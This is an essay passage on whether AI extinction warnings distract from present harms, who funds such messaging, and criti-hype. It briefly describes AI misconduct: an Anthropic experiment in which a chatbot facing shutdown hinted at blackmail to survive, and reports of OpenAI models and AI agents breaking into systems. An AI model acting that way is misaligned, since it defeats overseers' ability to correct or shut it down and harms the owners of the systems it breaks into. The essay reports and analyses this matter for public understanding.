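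Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are the best evidence on the first claim because they assigned people to different headlines and compared the results. They make it unlikely that a few extinction stories cause a large, immediate drop in concern about present harms, but they can't show what years of such stories do. As in many polls, people could also rate every harm highly without having to choose among them. The article's title is too broad because the experiments didn't include editors or legislators. An extinction story on a front page may replace a story about wrongful arrests, but the experiments didn't test this effect because the comparison group read no headlines.

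### What newspapers printed

If coverage of extinction has crowded out other coverage, there should be a lot of it. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news articles about AI published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to extract the negative effects each article described. Societal risks appeared in 50.6% of articles and existential risks in 7.24%. Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risks.

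Based on these figures, even if every article on existential risk had replaced one about an immediate harm, the loss would have been about one article in fourteen. But counting articles ignores prominence, and one front-page story may matter more than ten short items on inside pages. Allaham and colleagues could also retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages, and newspapers with paywalls may cover AI differently.

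Shares of coverage over a whole period can't show whether one subject displaced another; that requires following both over time. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, did this for opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers. They found 318 that mentioned AI between 2000 and October 2023, kept the 74 that were really about it, and had three academics judge whether each one stressed short-term risks, long-term risks or neither. The articles put more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards, a period that includes the pause letter and the extinction statement. Extinction might have been expected to dominate in Sweden, since Tegmark is Swedish and the country's media sometimes consult him as an expert. With only 74 articles spread over many years, the trend is suggestive at best, and short-term risks might have gained even more without the letter and the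 statement.

Coverage of immediate harms can fall for reasons other than talk of extinction. Bruinsma and colleagues cite an earlier study by Nguyen of mostly American news, in which 47% of articles centred on AI explicitly discussed risks such as surveillance and biased data. Such discussion became less common in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT and the famous open letters.

Talk of extinction seems most likely to have displaced present harms in coverage of one topic, the safety and failures of AI systems. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets devoted about the same share of their AI risk coverage to misinformation, roughly a fifth. On safety and failures, though, left-leaning outlets described chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control. Someone who reads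 only right-leaning outlets may therefore hear less about unreliable chatbots, but the study doesn't show that those outlets would have covered them otherwise.

### The argument, premise by premise

Critics usually assert the distraction hypothesis in a sentence or two. Swoboda and colleagues turned it into an argument so that they could examine each part:

1. Talk of extinction has four effects: (a) more hype and investment in AI; (b) technology executives who dominate policy discussions and argue for regulating themselves; (c) companies that steer public discussion towards future risks; and (d) political leaders who write laws for future AI.
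2. If talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
3. So talk of extinction distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anybody.

Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this, and may explain the fear of extinction too. AI executives are prominent in policy discussions, but tobacco and energy executives also became prominent while playing down the dangers of their products. On the third effect, Swoboda and colleagues reply that companies clearly care about immediate harms. In February 2024, for example, Google's chief executive called the biased and historically inaccurate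 pictures made by its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company withdrew the feature.

The point about causes is strong, and few critics have answered it. The Gemini example is weaker because it shows only that a company will deal with an immediate harm that embarrasses it in public, and a wrongly arrested man is much easier to ignore than a picture everyone is sharing. Swoboda and colleagues also go too far when they treat a lack of evidence for distraction as a reason to think there is little of it, since hardly anybody has looked for such evidence.

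Swoboda and colleagues argue that attention isn't always zero-sum, so more concern about extinction needn't mean less concern about present harms. People who start to worry about extinction may get interested in AI generally and then read about biased hiring software. But Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about discrimination might want companies to remove biased material from their training data, a step that someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

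Whether attention to one risk reduces attention to another depends on the setting. At a two-day summit it can, because time is limited. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and one covered threats to democracy, rights and fairness. This is probably the clearest case of displacement, though the organisers said they had left immediate harms to national governments and existing international bodies. Swoboda and colleagues think that was reasonable, and compare it to climate summits, which focus on global warming rather than habitat loss.

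### Laws, budgets and lock-in

The claim about governments and funders is the most important of the three, because a law would help the man whom the police arrested more than sympathy would. Bareis and colleagues argue that the story of catastrophic AI is already producing "political lock-in effects", in which an early decision makes later alternatives harder to choose. For example, if a government sets up an institute to study catastrophic risks and staffs it with specialists in those risks, they may recommend that it keep studying them.

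The definition of "AI safety" could also draw attention away from present harms. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) compares a world in which the term covers all harms from AI with one in which it covers only future catastrophes. In the second world, funders who want to support safety automatically give research on present harms a low priority, and politicians who want advice on safety don't consult the people who study those harms. This can happen without anyone deciding that a present harm such as biased software is unimportant. But the comparison is a thought experiment, and it doesn't show which of the two worlds we live in.

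Bareis and colleagues illustrate lock-in with Ursula von der Leyen's speech, Yoshua Bengio's work for the EU and the Californian bill on catastrophic risks, but they don't measure it. Bengio's role gave someone worried about extinction real influence, but it was only one appointment. The Californian case is nearly the opposite of what lock-in predicts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought it overlooked the dangers of smaller models, and he signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content.

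For their main research, Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI. They found that almost none considered who owns the computers or what limits the supply of chips and energy. This is a fair criticism of those papers. But the papers were chosen because they were about existential risk, so the review can't show that academics have stopped studying other subjects.

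They also argue that attention is limited, so resources spent on one possible future "inevitably" come from another future or from a present problem. This is true, but the other problem needn't involve AI. A foundation that starts funding work on extinction might give less to a museum.

The limited evidence on funding and law doesn't show that present harms lost out. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after a spring in which extinction was constantly in the news, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. The next month, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work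 on AI's present harms.

All this evidence is weakened by the fact that interest in every aspect of AI was growing quickly after ChatGPT. Spending on immediate harms could have doubled when, without the extinction warnings, it would have tripled. To test this, researchers would have to count something like committee hearings, bills and grants on each kind of harm over several years, and compare places where the warnings got a lot of attention with places where they got little. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe the distraction claim as contested and treat its effects on funding, regulation and institutions' agendas as open questions. The figures above are also mostly from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show what legislators have prioritized since AI agents began breaking into companies' systems.

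### Whether distraction would be a reason to stop

*Nature*'s editors wanted people to stop talking about doomsday, but even if such talk is distracting, it doesn't follow that people should stop. Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made the best-known reply, first with a colleague in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) and then alone in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). The later paper starts from the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

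Hospitals follow this rule when they examine many people with chest pains who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is much worse than wasting an hour. NASA did not follow it in January 1986, when managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage the seals on the shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle exploded and killed its crew of seven. Managers had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while NASA's engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

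Price suggests that we should be at least as careful with a technology that might kill everyone as we are with commercial flights, of which about one in 10 million has a serious accident. On this view, critics who want to set the risk aside need to be almost certain that it is negligible. He thinks *Nature*'s editors could not possibly have had the expertise to be that certain, and calls their dismissiveness "little short of reckless".

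One objection is that the rule would forbid almost anything, since somebody can always imagine a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks a man into handing over his wallet by promising him a vast reward. Price accepts that this is a problem in general, but replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. He is right about the published estimates, but they are mostly guesses, so his reply depends on how much weight experts' guesses deserve.

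Price's rule gives a good reason to investigate extinction, and *Nature*'s editors were wrong to treat the subject as unfit for serious discussion. But the rule doesn't determine how much time or money the investigation should get. It also doesn't rule out the distraction hypothesis, because a risk can deserve attention and still take it from something else. Price's answer is to plan for both kinds of risk together.

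Brauner and Chan's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* gives examples of what this might involve, such as outside audits of AI systems and human oversight of their decisions. A law that let independent testers examine face-recognition software before the police could buy it would help the man in the police cell, and the same testers might find dangerous abilities in a much larger model. A limit on how much computing power a company may use to train a model would not help him.

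## Who pays for the message and who gains from it

Emily Bender accuses AI companies of warning about extinction to draw attention away from the harm they already do. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser, instead accuses rich donors of paying for such warnings and turning Americans against AI. Much more money has gone into public messages about AI since 2025. Groups that fear superintelligence have paid popular video makers to talk about it, and a group backed by AI investors has paid others to promote American AI.

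### Four ways to pay for a message

Viewers can learn a lot about a video by finding out who chose the topic, who approved the script and what its maker told them about the funding.

| | Who chose the topic | Who approved the text | What the audience should hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent communication | The communicator | The communicator, or an editor with no stake in the subject | How the communicator earns a living |
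| Grant-funded communication | The funder, in broad terms | The communicator | Who gave the grant |
| Sponsored content | The sponsor, or both together | Often the sponsor | Who paid for this particular piece |
| Corporate publicity | The company | The company | That the speaker represents the company |

Whether the funder approves the text matters most. If a funder can block a video because of its conclusion, viewers are hearing the funder's message, whoever appears on screen. Independent communicators also need money, and many earn it from book sales or from advertisements beside their videos, which gives them their own reason to alarm people. Edge belongs in the grant-funded row because Jeffrey Epstein gave it money but there is no evidence that he approved its essays.

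In *Everybody Who Isn’t “Viewers Like You”* (2026), the physics blogger 4gravitons distinguishes truth-tellers, who teach what is already known, from truth-seekers, whose audience wants their judgement. Government departments and company foundations pay for children's educational television, and hardly anyone objects, because material like the alphabet isn't disputed. The same funding would be a problem for a journalist. YouTube viewers often can't tell which of the two they are watching.

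The distinction is useful, but teaching people about the danger of extinction is not much like teaching them the alphabet. A grant to explain how neural networks learn is like a grant to *Sesame Street*, but a grant to warn that they may kill everyone funds one side of an open dispute, so viewers have more reason to want to know about the grant.

On 5 September 2026 Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist who assesses other people's scientific claims on YouTube, published a video about an offer she had refused. According to Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a lobbying organisation that wouldn't name its funder had offered her a high fee to warn that AI was about to destroy humanity. It had already written the script, which specified the papers she should cite and how frightened she should look. 4gravitons, who attributes the offer to effective altruists, thinks it would have been reasonable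 for a YouTuber who mainly teaches. That would be true if the funder had only suggested a topic, but on Hossenfelder's account it also wanted to control the text and stay anonymous, unlike the donors listed before a children's programme. Her account is the only evidence of the offer, and Huxiu found no further trace of the money.

Video makers enforce some standards on each other. Several criticised Johnny Harris, who had left the news site Vox for YouTube, over his accuracy, sources and disclosure of commercial deals. He then began listing his sources under his videos, according to UTS (2026).

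### The paid networks

For about a decade, donors worried about superintelligence spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to convince universities, laboratories and governments of the risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how they have more recently tried to reach the general public through people who already have an audience.

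ControlAI, a British non-profit, says in its *2025 Impact report* that it works "to avert the extinction risks posed by superintelligence". It mostly lobbies, and reports briefing more than 200 parliamentarians in little over a year. The videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 got just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration with another channel got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the science show *SciShow* got 1.8 million.

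The Frame Fellowship trains creators rather than buying single videos. Mox, one of the organisations behind it, had pitched a fellowship of this kind as "an opportunity for attention arbitrage", estimating that a dollar spent on AI safety videos bought about 120 minutes of viewing. According to *The Frame Fellowship*, 11 fellows lived in San Francisco for eight weeks between January and March 2026, with flights, housing, meals and a stipend provided. 60% of what they published in that time had to be about AI's effects on society, such as automation at work or the risk of catastrophe. The founder's post, *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, reports more than 260 pieces and an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 views per piece. One *SciShow* episode got a quarter as many views as the whole fellowship. The post also asks for donations, so the founder had a reason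 to choose flattering figures.

The 60% rule sets the topic but not the conclusion, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, covers AI mainly through its effects on jobs. The funding that came afterwards may matter more. About 60% of the fellows went on to get money or contracts from groups such as ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Seismic Foundation. A fellow who concluded that the danger was imaginary could have followed the rule, but would probably have found it harder to get such funding in April.

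The second fellowship ran from September to November 2026 and had 14 creators. *Meet the fellows* lists several who would work inside AI safety organisations. One, an investigative journalist, was to make accountability videos with the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. If the host organisation can reject a fellow's video, the work is closer to publicity than to grant-funded communication.

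The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through its media accelerator and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Its published terms, in *Digital Media Accelerator*, require creators to disclose its support. Since September 2026 it has favoured content about the industry's "race-to-replace", emerging harms and loss of control. The terms don't mention approving scripts, but the institute has little need to approve them if it chooses applicants who already agree with it. It also recommended a $250,000 grant to engage storytellers in the mass media, in *AI Narrative Project* (2026), and Huxiu reports that it spent $8 million on advertisements in key states. In the advertisements, a mother argued for regulating AI by talking about her child's suicide rather than about extinction.

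It is harder to tell who chose or approved the message of *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat from superintelligence. Its trailer has had 5.8 million views on YouTube, though that doesn't show how many people watched the film. The trailer features Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now runs a research non-profit and urges other people in AI safety to explain their findings to the public. The Inquirer treats the film as part of the same drive, but doesn't report that any safety group paid for it.

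The industry has its own network. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political fund with $100 million for politicians friendly to AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that an affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, was set up that October to advertise the industry's legislative aims. By the end of August 2026 the non-profit had about $50 million in cash and was starting a campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). At $100,000 a month, the Future of Life Institute's accelerator would take more than forty years to spend $50 million.

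Build American AI also hired influencers. *The Influence Machine* describes how a marketing agency offered lifestyle creators $5,000 per video in April 2026 to talk about China and AI. The agency chose women with left-leaning audiences and supplied sample scripts, one of which ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" If this account, which relies on reporting by *WIRED*, is right, the payer chose the topic and drafted the text, and viewers were not to learn who had paid. Hossenfelder's offer would have worked in much the same way for the opposite message.

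### Hank Green

Hank Green, an author and one of YouTube's best-known science presenters, took ControlAI's money for the *SciShow* episode. In unsponsored videos on his personal channel, he has also interviewed Nate Soares, Senator Bernie Sanders and critics of the AI companies' hype. Asked what he believes, he told the Inquirer, "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'", but added that he is a very optimistic person and that the technology is very weird.

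No single label fits Green, but his videos are easier to classify. The interviews are independent communication, and the *SciShow* episode is sponsored content, whatever he thinks of its subject. *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), published on fromjason.xyz, criticizes the episode because "the video itself is the advertisement", not because Green hid the sponsor. Sponsors usually buy a short message inside a video about something else, such as a plug for a screen protector in a tablet review, but ControlAI paid for an episode about its own cause, which ended by recommending ControlAI.

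This description is fair, so it matters who approved the script, but neither the essay nor the Inquirer says. Green's scepticism is some reassurance that he wasn't simply passing on a conviction. But a viewer who heard him describe a looming catastrophe would probably have liked to know that he leaned towards thinking the worst version was silly.

The essay also points out that Green read out the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement almost word for word but left out "extinction". Viewers heard a milder claim than the one the signatories had endorsed or the one on ControlAI's website. Green may have wanted to avoid frightening people, or found the word embarrassing. The omission doesn't suggest that ControlAI dictated the text, because the group boasts of speaking to lawmakers "without mincing words".

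The essay also wrongly disputes Green's description of the statement as one that Nobel Prize winners had signed. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis both signed it and won Nobel Prizes the following year.

### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Drew Spartz has more than 300,000 subscribers on Species, his YouTube channel about AI safety. One of his videos covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot facing shutdown hinted that it might blackmail someone to prevent it, and hardly anyone watched. Then he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail he found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

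Changing one word in the title probably helped a great deal, but the 10 million views don't show how much. Spartz didn't run a second copy of the video under the old title for comparison, and YouTube sometimes starts recommending a video weeks after it appears.

The experiment was artificial. Huxiu points out that the widely quoted 96% blackmail rate came from a closed scenario in which the researchers had deliberately blocked every legitimate way out, and that the rate under normal conditions was zero. Anthropic included these limits in its report, but headlines, which have little room for such conditions, and short videos mostly dropped them. In the terms of risk amplification, Spartz was a station that made the signal more dramatic without inventing anything. An experiment like this can still be worth knowing about, because it shows what a model may do when it has no legitimate options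 left.

Spartz had an incentive to choose the more frightening word even without being paid to, because views bring a channel subscribers and often advertising money. Sponsor disclosure rules don't cover this incentive. ControlAI's collaborations have titles in the same style, such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

### Do the warnings advertise the product?

In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on the hype it attacks. Such a critic accepts a company's claim that its product will transform everything, but argues that the result will be terrible instead of wonderful. The company may dislike that conclusion, but the critic has still reinforced its claim that the product is powerful. New Lines Magazine's *AI hype and panic are two sides of the same coin* applies a similar idea to chatbots.

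Bender and Alex Hanna develop the argument in *The AI Con* (2025). As Religion News Service summarises it, people who promote AI take the apocalyptic scenarios as confirmation that the technology "is powerful and worth investing in". Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, jokes in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that AI that can wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails". When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic warning that AI could kill everyone, he insisted that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that a warning can be sincere and still work as marketing, and notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI were hoping to sell shares to the public.

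The subheading of Philip Ball's October 2026 essay in *Prospect* calls AI extinction "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". Ball argues that the companies have set the terms of the debate by drawing on older stories about intelligent machines. In his account, they present their founders as men so clever that ordinary people can't understand what they build, and they treat technical progress as a law of nature. This framing implies that only the builders can judge the danger and that nobody can stop them. He thinks people should challenge it rather than argue over the probability of extinction.

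Serazio makes a claim about the effect of the warnings, and Ball also makes one about their origin. Vernor Vinge, Bill Joy and Nick Bostrom had all published warnings by 2002, thirteen years before OpenAI existed, which counts against Ball's claim about origin. Ball says that the warnings are nothing new and mentions Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The warnings also influenced the industry, since worry about AI was one reason for founding OpenAI. The industry could still have spread and exploited warnings that it didn't originate, and most of Ball's essay depends only on this weaker claim.

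Many of the people who give the warnings also want the companies to stop. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky would make it illegal to build what OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, draws a similar conclusion from the companies' own statements. It would be strange for a company to commission advertising that asks the government to shut it down. Vinsel's argument still holds, because criti-hype can be unintentional. Altman's remark that Yudkowsky helped inspire OpenAI is the best example of a warning that attracted people to build AI.

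The companies have asked for regulation too, which would be odd if they only wanted customers. Critics answer that rules can benefit a large company. OpenAI could afford a licence that costs millions of dollars, but the expense might shut down a small rival or a group that gives its model away. The fromjason.xyz essay suggests that the talk of extinction is meant to bring about such rules, and quotes the programmer Carl Brown, who thinks ControlAI behaves like "a propaganda arm of the AI industry".

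This explanation is plausible for some proposals, but AI companies disagree about regulation. Brockman helps fund a campaign against burdensome regulation, while political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and others attack safety advocates as "doomers" whose rules would favour Anthropic. Anthropic replies that governing AI well requires closer scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. If OpenAI's leaders thought fear of extinction was good for business, their allies would have little reason to spend so much fighting the people who spread it.

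Commercials also suggest that warnings of extinction don't sell AI subscriptions, since companies would presumably advertise the risk if they did. Serazio studied more than seventy television advertisements for AI and found that they promised efficiency and help for entrepreneurs. Others offered to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026), the economics blogger Smith imagines a salesman for a microwave oven that cooks food perfectly, paralyses the family and has a 2 to 25 percent chance of doing something much worse.

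Investors are a more likely audience for these warnings than customers, because they may care more about a technology's power than its popularity. The critic Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, says that stories of escaping agents impress investors. A researcher could test this by showing two groups of investors the same company's plans, adding a warning of extinction for only one group, and asking what they would pay for a share. The advertising argument is a reasonable but untested guess about investors, and it doesn't explain well how the companies sell AI to everyone else.

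The clearest example of a warning appearing alongside a price comes from Huxiu. In announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic warned that AI had crossed a dangerous threshold and that there was no going back. Lower on the same page, it gave the price of access for selected organisations, $125 per million tokens (word fragments) of output. The warning made the product look valuable, but it was about a specific ability that buyers could check for themselves, and a tool can be both dangerous and worth paying for.

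### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks argued that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had caused Americans' distrust of AI. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports Weiss-Blatt's finding that a few donors had given more than $1 billion to study or reduce that risk. They include Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency trader since convicted of fraud. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave by far the most. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement is "top down" rather than grassroots.

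She is right that a small number of people have paid for much of the work, and journalists who quote three institutes should check whether all three have the same donor. But much of the $1 billion paid for research, including technical work at the AI companies themselves, rather than for advertising. Luke Muehlhauser, who left MIRI for Open Philanthropy, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that "public argumentation is a small portion of the needed work".

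As evidence that the money changed public opinion, Sacks cites a poll in which 83% of people in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. This gap is almost no evidence of donors' influence, because the two countries differ in so many other ways, including how freely people criticise a technology their government promotes.

The timing and content of the public's unease about AI don't fit well with the idea that donors caused it, either. In Pew's polls, unease jumped in 2023 and has barely moved since, but the paid video networks began only in 2025. Donors could still have contributed earlier by supporting the groups behind the letters of 2023. But Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears are about cheating, bias and job losses, "not the ones the billionaires talk about". The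 polls support him, since the public ranks extinction near the bottom of its worries about AI.

Others have extended the charge to the press. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* attacks the Tarbell fellowship, which pays the salaries of reporters covering AI at outlets including Bloomberg and *The Guardian*, partly with money from Open Philanthropy. The funder chooses the beat, but as long as the outlet's editors approve the articles, this is grant-funded journalism rather than sponsored content. Readers should still be able to find out about the funding.

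In October 2025, Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, suggested that certain AI safety advocates served themselves or billionaires. The safety groups that spoke to Zeff (2025) for *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* called this intimidation. Sacks has his own stake in the debate, because he invests in technology companies and has since launched his own political fund for AI.

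Moskovitz and Tallinn, who fund warnings about AI, were early investors in Anthropic, so they could profit from a company that builds it. Some groups' proposals serve that financial interest better than others. Rules that Anthropic could meet more easily than its rivals might raise the value of the two men's shares, while the ban on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute wants would probably lower it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. He worries that many are "too cozy" with the companies to propose anything that would really hurt them.

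### Do the warnings incite violence?

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Security staff put out the fire, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. A blog in his name had discussed human extinction and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he would face charges including attempted murder.

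According to The Verge, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "doomers" had helped to incite the attack and called it "the logical outcome" of the book's message. Altman first connected the attack with a critical article about him, and wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives". He later said he regretted his choice of words about the article. In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, Tan combined the accusation of incitement with the one about donors, blaming a "billion-dollar ideology".

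The most careful version of the argument is in an essay by Jordan Shatal, which The AI Daily Brief summarises. Shatal asks what moral theory allows someone who believes AI companies are about to kill everyone to do no more than write opinion articles. If only consequences matter, a larger harm justifies a more extreme response.

But even on that view, an extreme response is justified only if it works. Burning one executive's gate would not stop the other laboratories, and it would discredit the campaign for an international ban, which Soares and Yudkowsky think is the only way to stop them. Most moral theories also forbid attacking people in their homes. Shatal's question applies equally to anyone who says a policy will kill millions, including campaigners on climate change and nuclear weapons, and few people conclude that those campaigners should keep quiet. If such warnings are incitement,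 Altman has contributed to it too, because he signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction.

Activists still have some responsibility for how they speak to frightened young people. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that both groups condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. Tan calls him a PauseAI member. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* makes both statements look incomplete. It reports that he had posted on PauseAI's chat server in December that "it's time to actually act", and that a moderator had warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. An account on a chat server isn't membership in the usual sense, but it does mean he had been among the group's followers.

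The attack is a reason to choose words carefully and to say plainly that violence is wrong. But even if the warnings did lead to it, they could still be accurate, because the attack isn't evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

### Interested people can be right

Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of its source the genetic fallacy. A locksmith who warns about burglaries has locks to sell, but the warning may still be true, and the way to check is to look at the crime figures. Adelstein makes this point about AI, writing that some rich people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it", but their agreement doesn't show that the risk is serious either.

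What someone gains from giving a warning matters more when they offer only their word for it. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction at over 10%, nobody can check the estimate, so it is reasonable to ask what he gains by giving it. But anyone can examine an argument about why machines might resist correction, whoever paid for the video in which it appears. Similarly, it is true that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, whether the story helped or hurt OpenAI's share price.

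Money can mislead people by changing how often they hear a claim, even when the claim is true. Someone who sees five of the Frame Fellowship's 260 pieces in a month, from a teacher, a comedian and three gadget reviewers, may think that five people became alarmed independently, when one programme had required all of them to cover AI. Viewers could make the same mistake about five lifestyle influencers who all suddenly started to worry about China. Naming the funder under each video would let viewers notice the connection, which is why the Future of Life Institute's disclosure rule is worth having and why Build American AI's failure to disclose was worse than its scripts.
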